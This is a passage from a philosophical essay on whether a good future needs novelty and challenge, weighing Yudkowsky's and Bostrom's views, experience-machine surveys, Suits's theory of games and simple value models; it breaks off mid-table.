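Yudkowsky replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought their lives looked the same to Hanson only because Hanson was viewing them from such a distance.

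Another reader compared people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*. The reader argued that bowlers enjoy bowling even if it might bore Yudkowsky, and that ever more complex games would be wasted on them. They suggested dividing the universe's resources equally between the two groups and letting the bowlers enjoy their half for longer. Someone replied that devoted *Mario Kart* players may notice new details in every race, and that they often play with friends, who are hard to predict. But another commenter thought that counting a repeat viewing of the same film as novelty stretches the word far beyond its ordinary meaning.

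Yudkowsky's answer succeeds against Hanson's examples, since a trader who uses the same method every year still deals with new markets. But it makes his claim harder to test. If small differences count as novelty, Peer's table legs might be varied too, because no two pieces of wood have the same grain. Yudkowsky would have to say that Peer learns nothing from the grain, which a carver might dispute.

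Other critics think people value novelty only as a means. One reader described boredom as complaints from parts of the brain whose goals the current activity isn't serving. If so, someone who was making progress towards all her goals would have no use for boredom and would lose nothing if it were removed.

*Against Against Boredom*, a post on LessWrong, objects that removing boredom would serve our feelings and not our well-being. It also argues that removing boredom is unnecessary because we could fill the world with interesting things instead. The post gives a toy theory of an agent that tries to keep as many future states as possible within its reach, so it would avoid getting stuck in one pleasant routine. A problem with this theory is that an agent could keep every option open and never take any of them.

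### The case for accepting bliss

A hedonist can say that the people in the blissful future lack nothing they could miss. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium (matter arranged to produce pure pleasure) once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom treats safe wireheading as the worst case for people in a world without practical problems, because anyone who found nothing better to do could still live in perfect bliss. He thinks it disgusts us because the closest things we have, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow. A better version might let someone walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy she felt at the birth of her first child and the excitement Einstein felt at his first glimpse of relativity, then feel a different mixture on an afternoon walk somewhere else.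 The technology could also supply a sense of meaning, since people often say that a drug trip was the most meaningful experience of their lives.

Bostrom's version of bliss is varied, so someone who objects only to repetition could accept it, but it would still be unacceptable to someone who thinks the feelings would be false because nothing in the woods deserves them.

The hedonist can also explain why the blissful future sounds bad. When we imagine it, we picture watching the same hour on a loop. That would bore us, but it wouldn't bore people who forget the hour each time. The hedonist might add that we evolved to dislike repetition, so we would recoil from it even if it weren't bad. This argument is weaker, because we also evolved to like pleasure, and hedonists don't conclude from that that pleasure is worthless.

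### Surveys about the experience machine

The best-known test of hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you want for the rest of your life. Once inside, you won't remember plugging in. You can program some uncertainty into your experiences, and friendly aliens look after the machines, so nobody else needs you to stay outside.

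The experience machine tests whether people want real events as well as experiences. It doesn't test whether they value variety, because the machine could provide a different adventure every day. The thought experiment is relevant to another mind in *Value is Fragile*, one that constantly feels it has made a discovery or found the perfect lover but never actually does.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 71 per cent did. Nozick's supporters think the best explanation is that reality matters in itself, so the strength of their argument depends on how weak the alternative explanations are.

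People may instead refuse because they don't accept the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that ignored part of the description, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers considers the best explanation to be status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

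In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the story. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. When he didn't describe their real life, they split about evenly, although most should have left if they strongly preferred reality. The groups were small, and leaving the machine would also have meant losing every relationship they knew. One of Cosker-Rowland's objections, in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017), is that De Brigard's version has its own status quo bias, because staying in the machine is now the easy choice.

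Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. Participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In a 2011 trial, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) said Boris should choose the machine. When Boris was simply offered a permanent place in a machine, 45 of 93 (48 per cent) said he should take it. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Weijers concluded that his new story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

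Advising a stranger may have affected people's choices more than the status quo did. Only about 16 per cent of students chose the machine for themselves, compared with 48 per cent who chose it for Boris when he had just received the offer. The wording and the participants differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to advising a stranger. But people may be more attached to their own lives than to reality in general. Hindriks and Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them similar experiences than to enter a machine.

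These surveys weaken one popular argument against the blissful future but give us little reason to want it. Even in Weijers's fairest version, two-fifths of the students wanted Boris to choose reality, and the majority's opinion doesn't settle what is good for him.

### How many people want an interesting life

Research on psychologically rich lives gives more direct evidence about variety. In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue that a good life can be rich with or without being happy or meaningful. A rich life contains varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world, and some of them can be unpleasant. A happy life typically has comfort, joy and security, while a meaningful one typically has purpose and contributes to others. On these descriptions, the quiet future resembles the happy life and the varied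 future resembles the rich one.

In a 2020 study by Oishi and colleagues, 3,728 people in nine countries chose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life. Depending on the country, 50 to 70 per cent chose the happy life, 14 to 39 per cent the meaningful one, and 7 to 17 per cent the rich one. Richness may matter slightly more to people than these choices suggest, since about 28 per cent of Americans said that undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives richer.

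A minority prefers richness when it means less happiness, so Yudkowsky's claim looks less universal than he suggests. But nobody in the study had to choose between variety and total repetition. People who chose a happy life probably assumed it would include holidays, new films and new conversations. They may care a lot about having some novelty but little about having much more.

People also seem to overestimate how much variety they will want. In 1990, Itamar Simonson found that students who chose snacks for several weeks in advance picked a wider variety than students who chose each week. In experiments that Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman published in 1999, people often switched from a favourite song to one they liked less, and enjoyed it less than they would have enjoyed a repeat of the favourite. Someone planning a future for other people could easily make the same mistake.

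### Ten good days

The choice between songs is a small version of a general problem. Suppose that a person can live one day worth 10 ten times, or ten different days worth 9 each. Simple addition gives 100 for the repeated day and 90 for the different ones. But if the kth time through a day counts for only 1/k of its value, the repeated day is worth

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

and the different days are still worth 90. The result depends on how much a repeat counts:

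| Value of each repeat | Ten times the best day | Ten different days |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the first time | 100 | 90 |
| Nine-tenths of the first time | 91 | 90 |
| Half of the first time | 55 | 90 |
| 1/k for the kth time | 29.3 | 90 |
| Nothing | 10 | 90 |

A slight discount on repeats is enough to make the different days better, because they are nearly as good without it. The 1/k rule discounts repeats much more steeply, making a million of them worth about 144, the same as 16 different days.

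People enjoy most things less when they repeat them, which may make this rule sound reasonable. But if the person enjoys the tenth day less, we should already have valued it below 10, and discounting it again would count the same loss twice. The rule changes the result only if a tenth day that feels exactly as good as the first is still worth less, which a hedonist has no reason to accept.

An objective-list theorist has a better reason to prefer the ten different days, and it doesn't require a special rule. Suppose that 6 of a day's 10 units of value come from pleasure and 4 come from understanding something for the first time. Repeating the day adds pleasure but no further understanding, so living it ten times is worth 60 + 4 = 64, compared with 100 for ten different days. But each repeat still adds 6, so a million repeats are worth about six million. On this account, the blissful future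 lacks something important but is still very good.

The 1/k rule also gives bad results for suffering. Ten identical days of torture, each worth −10, would count as −29.3 instead of −100, so a torturer who did the same thing every day would count as doing less harm than one who varied his methods. A defender could apply the rule only to good experiences, but would need to explain why. Separating pleasure from understanding avoids the problem, because the tenth day of torture hurts as much as the first.

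Any discount for repeated days also needs a test for when two days are the same. If only exact copies count, changing the wallpaper restores a day to its full value, much like changing the colour of the pixels in Yudkowsky's video game. If similar days also count, a contented person's day is worth almost nothing after thousands of others like it, and few contented people would agree with that.

### Identical lives

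A discount between lives is harder to defend. Suppose two people on distant planets live exactly the same life without knowing about each other. If the second life counts for half, a doctor who could save only one of two strangers should let the one with a duplicate die, even though her life is as good for her as it would be if she were unique. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that the whole universe may be infinite. If so, each of us might already have endless duplicates, and the 1/k rule would make all our lives nearly worthless.

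Some philosophers doubt that an exact duplicate of a brain adds any experience. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in the same state have twice as much experience as one. If he is right, torturing both brains is worse than torturing one.

Variety might be good for the world even if it isn't good for anybody in particular, much as some people think a planet with more species is better. We could then count every life in full and add a bonus for variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future of nearly identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, and say it could lose almost all value if diversity matters. But a large bonus could lead us to choose varied lives worth 9 over identical lives worth 10, which would make people worse off for the sake of a pattern most of them will never see.

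Rejecting any bonus leads to a different problem. If the value of the future is just the sum of the value of its parts, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arrangement could be a whole planet over a long period, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. Someone who finds a universe of sugar cubes disappointing has to either hope that the best arrangement is big enough to contain a varied society or deny that value adds up this way.

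### Compared with suffering

Views that give priority to suffering tend to favour the quiet future. Strict negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering matters, so the quiet and blissful futures are both perfect, as an empty universe would be, and the varied one is worse because of its frustrations. In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor proposes a related view of experience, on which a state of mind cannot be improved if it contains no craving for anything to be different. Boredom is bad on this view because a bored person wants to be doing something else, but a contented person gains nothing from having fun instead.

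Many people give suffering extra weight but think other things count too. Suppose a typical day in the varied future contains 10 units of enjoyment and 1 of suffering, while a typical day in the quiet future contains 3 units of enjoyment and no suffering. If suffering counts w times as much as enjoyment, the varied day is worth 10 − w and the quiet day is worth 3. The varied future is better if w is less than 7 and worse if w is more than 7.

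This treats losing at chess as the same sort of thing as agony. Someone might give preventing agony absolute priority over adding fun, but still think an interesting life is worth ordinary frustration. She could then prefer the varied future, provided nobody in it suffered terribly. Her view seems more plausible than strict negative utilitarianism, which gives a happy person no reason to regret an early, painless death except the suffering it causes or the relief it prevents.

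Preventing suffering could also matter more as civilisation grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views that cap the value of good things and add up good and bad things separately. On such views, a civilisation across all the stars we can reach could fall well short of the best future because of a single star system's worth of suffering. Once the value of good things was near its cap, no amount of extra fun would make up the difference.

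### Compared with extinction

Human extinction would end all fun, along with everything else people value in their own lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. They place other futures on this scale by comparing them with gambles between those two outcomes. For example, a future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

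We can place the quiet future on the scale by asking which gambles we would trade it for. Someone who would give it up for a 60 per cent chance of the best future, but not for a 40 per cent chance, thinks it is worth between 0.4 and 0.6. Many people would probably refuse even the 60 per cent chance, because it would carry a 40 per cent chance that billions of contented people lose everything. People who refuse think the lack of fun removes less than half of the value the future could have had.

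Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such judgements may be badly wrong. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy and free, with a wide range of cultures to choose from, and argue that even this could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be too small, mistreat digital minds, or ban the most valuable experiences. Its people might not notice, especially if they had engineered themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives. Peer is an example of how this could happen to one person.

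They illustrate the danger by supposing that the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value in that range, the factors average 0.5 but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. Now suppose that a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on fun. Its average score is 0.73, but its value is

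0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

This is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's claim that one missing value can ruin the future, and it makes the claim easier to question. If fun is a factor and a future has none, the product is 0, so billions of contented lives are worth no more than extinction, which is very hard to believe. The formula gives more sensible results if a lack of fun can reduce the product of the other factors by at most, say, half. Critics have also pointed out that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so this model cannot represent a future worse than extinction.

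MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that work on improving the futures in which we survive is roughly as high a priority as work on surviving. He thinks improving those futures is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably the harder one to make progress on. In the simplest version of the argument, the expected value of the future is the chance of survival times the expected value if we survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the expected value if we survive is 0.1, for a total of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the total to 0.1, while raising the value if we survive to 0.5 would raise the total to 0.4.

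The argument depends heavily on that 0.1. If a typical surviving future is worth 0.8, the total is 0.64, and making survival certain or perfecting the futures in which we survive would each add 0.16. The argument also covers every way a surviving future could fall short, and a lack of fun is only one of them. Someone could accept all of MacAskill's reasoning and still think that the treatment of digital minds matters far more than fun.

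Extinction is also permanent, whereas people in a quiet future might get bored and change it. They would be much less likely to do so if they had removed their capacity for boredom. So even someone who thinks a quiet future would be good has a reason to be careful about removing boredom, because people without it might never find out they could have had something better.

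## Whether chosen challenges can replace necessary work

The varied future is only possible if people have things worth attempting, and these would be harder to find if machines did everything better. A woman might still build a boat, but she would know that a machine could build a better one overnight. Her effort might then seem pointless and the difficulty artificial, because she could ask the machine to take over at any time.

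Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls such a world post-instrumental, because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates "shallow redundancy" from "deep redundancy". Under shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but can turn to hobbies, sport, nature and conversation. Under deep redundancy, hobbies lose their practical point too. Tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and machines edit new skills directly into their brains. Someone who runs to stay healthy, or studies Portuguese to talk to her in-laws, no longer needs to do either. Bostrom compares people in this position to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and has to decide what to do with it.

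### A screen that says "YOU WIN"

In his essay on high challenge, Yudkowsky follows a familiar prediction to an absurd conclusion. Machines will do all the work, so people will play computer games to avoid boredom. But games take effort, so someone will write programs that help players through the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy, since players would then collect gold and experience points faster, and this reasoning ends with a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever.

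The reasoning wrongly assumes that people play for the gold. Yudkowsky concludes that, over the long run, people need goals that are good to pursue and not just good to achieve. He doesn't think this applies to every goal. If someone had spent twenty happy years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should buy it, because the patients matter more than her fun. But curing cancer can't occupy a civilisation forever, because the work ends once people have a cure.

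He wants goals of the other kind to involve real effort, a real victory and a real person to experience both. In a race, it matters that the other runners exist and that nobody has secretly arranged the result. He is less happy with computer games as a replacement for work, calling them synthetic work that can be artificial and isolating. He would prefer to remove bad work to make room for better work. In Bostrom's world, though, machines would do the better work too, and artificial challenges might be the only ones left.

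One of his readers had given up an online game for a related reason. The reader said that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is an invention in real life but cheating in a game. The reader meant this as a complaint, but the philosopher Bernard Suits thought that something close to it was what made an activity a game.

### What makes golf a game

Suits, who taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published *The Grasshopper* in 1978. It is a dialogue whose hero is the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has four parts, which Ridge illustrates with golf:

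| Part of the definition | Golf | Climbing Everest |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that we can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole | The climber is at the summit |
| Permitted means | Hitting the ball with a club | Walking and climbing |
| Rules that forbid easier means | No dropping the ball in by hand | No helicopter |
| Acceptance of the rules for the sake of playing | She obeys them because she wants to play golf | She obeys them because she wants to climb |

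The last part separates games from other activities with inconvenient rules. A surgeon could start operating sooner if she didn't scrub her hands, but she accepts the rule to protect her patient, so surgery isn't a game.

Suits also distinguishes getting the ball into the hole from winning, which we can only describe by referring to the rules. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes Suits as saying that a player who cheats to take the pot has changed his aim from winning a game to getting money. In the same way, a machine that drops a golfer's ball into the hole has not played golf for her. If the woman with the boat only wants a boat, a machine that builds one makes her effort pointless, but it can't replace her work if she wants to build it by hand.

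Ridge thinks Suits's definition is both too broad and too narrow. It seems to count parliamentary debates as games, and it implies that someone who cheats with a marked deck all evening never played poker. He prefers to define a game with several players partly by their commitments to one another to follow the rules and pursue the goal. Golf and chess are games under both definitions, but only Ridge's includes another person who expects you to try.

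### Suits's utopia and his doubt about it

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, describes the future in which Suits sets his argument. When someone thinks of a house she wants, machines read her mind and build it. According to Ridge, Suits says that people would also have nothing left to discover, and that love, friendship and art could not fill the gap. That leaves games, where the striving is part of what people value. People could bring back other activities by treating them as games. A carpenter could build a house because carpentry is difficult, even though nobody needs the house.

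Suits supports this with an argument about prudence, which he defines as giving up something good only when that is necessary for something better, and trying to make such sacrifices as rare as possible. If that effort succeeded completely, no sacrifices would remain, so work would disappear and people would need something worth doing for itself. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the activity has to be a game. Friends who lack nothing can still enjoy talking to each other. Ridge is also unconvinced that playing games is the supreme good, though he accepts that playing good games is one of the things worth doing for their own sake.

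Suits expected utopian games to be far better than ours. Research Outreach (2020) quotes his prediction that people will see the inventors of these games as "the ludic Einsteins of the future". Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that nobody today can imagine the culture these games would belong to, so we have no good reason to believe playing them is the ideal life. This is a serious problem for a claim about the best possible life, but it matters less for fun because we already know some good games. The harder question is how long they would last.

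Suits himself doubted that people could bear to live this way. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes the passage near the end of the book where the utopians decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then their neighbours, that houses built by people are worth more than houses built by computers, and then they ban computer-built houses. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks and that games are a way to pass the time between them. Earlier in the book, the Grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing a game without knowing it, and anyone who becomes convinced of this ceases to exist.

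Suits's utopians still have fun, but they stop believing that what they do matters, and they recover that belief only by deceiving themselves. The philosopher Avery Kolers, whose view Ridge summarizes, thinks people can live without the deception. A game is trivial from the outside but feels important while we are playing it, and Kolers thinks a whole life can be rewarding in the same way. But a chess player can stop playing and do something she considers serious, whereas the utopians can only move on to another game.

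### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has stayed popular even though machines play it better than people do, which suggests that people don't need to outperform machines to enjoy a challenge. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts are inactive, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Players could let a program choose every move, but most accept the rules, as Suits describes, and websites ban those they catch cheating.

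Most players had little to lose, however. Chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, d. The weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chess club player rated 1,500 would expect to score about one point in every 2,200 games against a world champion rated 2,840. Players at her level had almost no chance against the best player in the world long before computers overtook humans.

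The change was greater for top players. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. But other professionals kept playing, and many learned from the machines. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed humans, the players made better decisions and tried new moves more often.

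So a challenge can still attract people when something else does it better. We can't tell from chess whether a life made up only of such challenges would be satisfying, because nearly all chess players also have jobs, families or studies where someone needs them. The Austrian village of Marienthal is a more worrying example. After its textile mill closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that the villagers did less with their free time, even though they had more of it, and borrowed about half as many library books as before. But they were also poor and anxious, which Bostrom's utopians would not be. Lottery winners aren't poor, and most of the 117 Ohio winners whom Richard Arvey and colleagues studied in 2004 had kept working. They may have wanted to be useful, or liked their colleagues, or not won enough to retire on.

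### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom defends life in a post-instrumental world by pointing to five sources of value that don't require anyone's effort to be necessary. Most of the examples here come from Astral Codex Ten:

| Source of value | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | A bliss more varied than any drug can give |
| Rich experience | Reading great books with the judgement of a great critic |
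| Activity for its own sake | Walking the dog or playing snooker |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest without help, or a task that a machine has designed to stretch you |
| Social and cultural purpose | Keeping a religious fast or honouring a grandmother's last request |

People could have the first two without doing anything, so having both doesn't guarantee fun. The third is very close to the working definition of fun, as long as the activity is absorbing. The purposes matter because most people try harder and pay closer attention when something depends on the result, which can make an activity more absorbing.

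Hammerton says that Bostrom shows how pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning, but that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these values against each other. Without knowing how to weigh them, we can't tell whether pleasure and beauty compensate enough. Hammerton admits that Bostrom may not have intended to go so deeply into the theory of value, but regrets that the book has no proper conclusion.

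Another weakness of artificial purposes is that a person who sets her own goal can usually drop it. If she decides to write a novel without the letter "e" and gets stuck on page 40, nothing stops her from using a few. A rule she can change whenever it becomes inconvenient is a poor obstacle, though other people can help her keep to it.

### How another person's wish can create a purpose

Suppose that Anna pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest by his own efforts, altering her brain if she can't otherwise make herself sad. Ben now has a practical reason to climb, since this is the only way to save Anna from sadness. Machines can't do it for him because she wants him to do it himself. The pledge also gives Anna a purpose, which is to provide one for Ben. Astral Codex Ten calls this idea of Bostrom's a little gimmicky.

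Suppose Anna's sadness would be worth −10 and Ben has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the summit. Once she has made the pledge, his attempt reduces her expected loss from 10 to 2, so the attempt does good. But without the pledge, the expected loss would have been zero. The pledge makes them better off overall only if having a purpose is worth more than 2 to them, apart from any harm that Ben prevents. Someone who thinks purpose is valuable only because it prevents harm should therefore tell Anna not to make the pledge.

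Most wishes that depend on a particular person are not like this. A girl playing in a concert wants her father to come, and a machine that looked and clapped exactly like him wouldn't be what she wanted. She didn't invent the wish to keep him busy. She would really be disappointed if he stayed at home, so he has a real reason to go, and no technology could replace him. A World Cup player is in a similar position, since millions of people want their own team to win and would not be satisfied if robots won on its behalf.

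In Bostrom's world the girl could edit her mind to remove the wish, but she probably wouldn't want to, because the wish is part of loving her father. Purposes of this kind could therefore last as long as people keep wanting things from one another. However, they might not give people enough to do. Her father still has to fill the rest of the week, and attending a concert doesn't take much skill.

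### A utopia of games

Danaher thinks that games could fill much of that time. In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that we should hasten its end. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life threatens well-being, because machines can undermine human achievement, distract people and manipulate them.

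Danaher considers two responses. In the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to keep up with them. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher rejects this because it would probably keep people working, with all the injustices of the present economy. He prefers a virtual utopia, where people would spend their time "inventing and playing games and exploring virtual realities" (Danaher, *Automation and utopia*). The players' skills, friendships and feelings would still be real, even if little outside the game depended on the result. Danaher's *Building a Postwork Utopia* extends the idea to longer lives. If machines have taken the jobs, healthy older people won't be able to pay for themselves by working longer, as supporters of life extension often say they would. He suggests that games may need a larger place in a very long life.

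Games protect achievement from machines, as Suits's definition implies, because their rules can exclude machines. They offer less protection against distraction and manipulation. A company can design a game that keeps people playing even if they don't enjoy it, and a much cleverer designer could presumably do this better. Danaher's utopia would need some way for players to tell whether they were still having fun.

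### Playing for the struggle

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) uses a distinction between achievement play and striving play to explain why an artificial goal can hold people's interest. An achievement player wants to win because she values winning, while a striving player takes on the goal of winning for a while because she values the struggle. The striving player has to try sincerely during the game, since she can't get absorbed in a struggle if she doesn't care how it turns out. Once the game ends she can drop the goal, even if she lost, whereas after missing a flight she would still need to get home.

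Nguyen argues that striving players are not secretly playing just to win. He gives the example of a player who tries as hard as he can during each game but refuses to read a strategy guide, because he would then beat his wife every time and spoil their games. If he only wanted to win, he would read it. Nguyen also discusses party games such as Twister, where the funniest moment is when everybody falls over. Falling is only funny if the players were trying to stay up, so they have to try in order to enjoy failing. This also applies to some of the fun Huang describes in being outmatched.

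A striving player doesn't want the screen that says "YOU WIN", because it gives her the goal without the struggle. She also has no particular reason to mind that a machine could win faster. An achievement player has more reason to mind, especially if, like Lee, she wanted to be the best there is.

Nguyen's account also explains what can go wrong. Games are appealing partly because players know exactly what to aim for. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scores are so enjoyable in games but so deadening in the rest of life, where people start chasing grades, rankings or step counts instead of what they originally cared about. A society centered on games would have many scores. Its members would need to be good at setting them aside, and we don't know whether people could keep doing that without anything serious to return to.

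### Achievement without stakes

Some philosophers doubt that overcoming an unnecessary obstacle is worth much. Ridge describes a debate on this between Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas. Hurka thinks difficult activities are good in themselves, at least when they are not practically impossible, and that an achievement is better when the steps towards the goal are more complex. He also thinks people who love a game for its difficulty gain something more, since it is good to love good things. Tasioulas replies, using an example from John Rawls, that counting blades of grass accurately and quickly is not good just because it is difficult. He thinks an achievement needs some other value behind it, and in games that value is usually play.

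If Tasioulas is right, achievement in a post-instrumental world would depend heavily on fun. Today, an engineer whose bridge is dull to build has still achieved something, because people need to cross the river. Without that need, there would be little reason to take on a dull and difficult project, unless the result was beautiful or someone wanted that particular person to make it. Ridge thinks the achievement sometimes explains the value of the play, and sometimes the reverse. That seems more plausible than either extreme, since a beautiful proof can be a fine achievement even if the mathematician was miserable working on it.

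Another view is that achievement, or at least a meaningful life, needs real stakes. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, people have to produce value in the world, which they couldn't do if their efforts were redundant. Bostrom accepts that his utopians would fail this test, but asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, since they would have more opportunity to do that than we have. He offers a theory of meaning that allows this but, as Hammerton points out, doesn't defend it against its rivals. The example of the girl's concert suggests that the utopians might also pass Metz's test more often than Bostrom admits, because a father who turns up produces something of value. They would still lose the kind of meaning that comes from stakes as high as a doctor's in an epidemic, but a world without epidemics is worth that loss, and a doctor who cares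 about her patients would agree.

Robin Hanson makes a different complaint on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says that Bostrom asks what people much like Bostrom would want, and that people from other times and places would find less in the book for them. It has little about honour, the joy of hearing one's defeated enemies lament, or having as many descendants as there are stars. Games could supply a good deal of honour but not the pleasures of conquest, which need real victims, though few people would count this against games. Hanson also doubts that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long, and he is more interested in what its more capable inhabitants would do. He may be right about all of this. That would make Bostrom's scenario less likely, but it wouldn't show that challenges have to be necessary to be worthwhile.

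Technology could also damage the games themselves. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, imagines that scientists understand weightlifting so fully that a computer can use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much she will lift in two years. The winner is then whichever gifted athlete never misses a session or, if people can buy robot bodies, whoever owns the best one. This would ruin a sport for spectators and for people who want to find out how good they are. It would do less harm to a striving player, who may enjoy the training even if she knows the result. Players could also change the rules, for instance by requiring identical bodies, or choose games such as football, where chance and opponents keep the result uncertain.

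Danger is harder to replace. Some climbers may feel that Everest doesn't count if a machine will catch them when they fall. Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside zones where the machines don't operate and a fall can kill. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but points out that a climber dying in a crevasse may change her mind and shout for help. The danger was never quite real if the machines come, but otherwise a society that could easily have saved her lets her die for a rule she no longer accepts. Alexander suggests a safe word, and wonders whether zones without one should be legal.

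## Checking a proposed future for fun

A plan for the future can promise sport, leisure and even real danger without showing that anyone would have fun. The procedure below checks a plan by following a hypothetical resident, Maria. Most of its questions come from design rules that Yudkowsky wrote for novelists and futurists. He argued for the rules mainly from examples and his own taste, so the last column lists any other support for them.

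| Step | Sign of failure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an ordinary day for one named resident | We learn what Maria is free from but not what she does | Studies of hedonic adaptation |
| Ask what she is still learning | She could have done everything just as well ten years ago | Experiments on learning and boredom |
| Ask which outcomes depend on her choices | Her day would end the same way if she stayed in bed | A few experiments, otherwise taste |
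| Ask whether anyone needs her | Nobody would miss her if she left | Mostly correlations |
| Repeat the questions for year 1,000 | The answers depend on things that run out | Models and arguments only |
| Ask whom the plan leaves out, and whether people can leave or reverse changes to their minds | Only the people it suits appear in it, or using the exit takes a wish that they have lost | Moral argument |

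A plan can fail one step and still be acceptable. For example, a contented gardener who learns little may still be having fun, but the planner should be able to explain why her life would stay good.

### An ordinary day

Naming a person in the proposed future makes it harder to describe life there only in general terms. "Citizens enjoy music and tennis" leaves out what Maria does at four o'clock on a wet Tuesday. *31 Laws of Fun* also warns against filling the day with things people ought to enjoy but don't, such as singing hymns in heaven. A reader who had spent two years at a bible college replied that the Bible's account of heaven never mentions endless hymns. The warning applies equally to secular plans that fill the day with pottery and chess.

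But a detailed description can make almost any life sound bad. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky discusses *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. Karnofsky quotes a summary of the book and finds that each sentence sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet he pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

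A flat description can make a good day sound dull. We can allow for this by describing a day in the life of a happy person today in the same tone. She answers emails, eats a sandwich, drives her son to football and watches half a film. If Maria's day in the proposed future sounds no duller than that, it probably seems dull because of how it is described.

### What she learns and makes

The second step is based on the experiments linking boredom to having nothing to learn. Yudkowsky adds that people should do more for themselves. *Living By Your Own Strength* points out that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while we depend on tools we couldn't make and don't understand. He would like people in a richer world to reverse this trend and to discover more for themselves instead of reading the answers.

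Some evidence suggests that people value things more when they make them. In a 2012 study by Michael Norton and colleagues, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents for it on average, while people who received one ready-made offered 48 cents. But these offers measure how much people valued the box and don't show how much fun they had building it.

A reader of *Living By Your Own Strength* objected that buying tools from a specialist leaves people free to learn what they want to learn. This seems right, since a cellist who had to build her own cello would have less time to play it. The useful part of Yudkowsky's rule is that Maria should understand at least some of what she does well enough to get better at it. The plan fails this step if every year she gets more buttons with effects that are harder to understand.

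### What depends on her

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants someone to make at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it hands her $250. Whether she has lived by her own strength depends on what it would have done otherwise:

| The AI's policy | If she works | If she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
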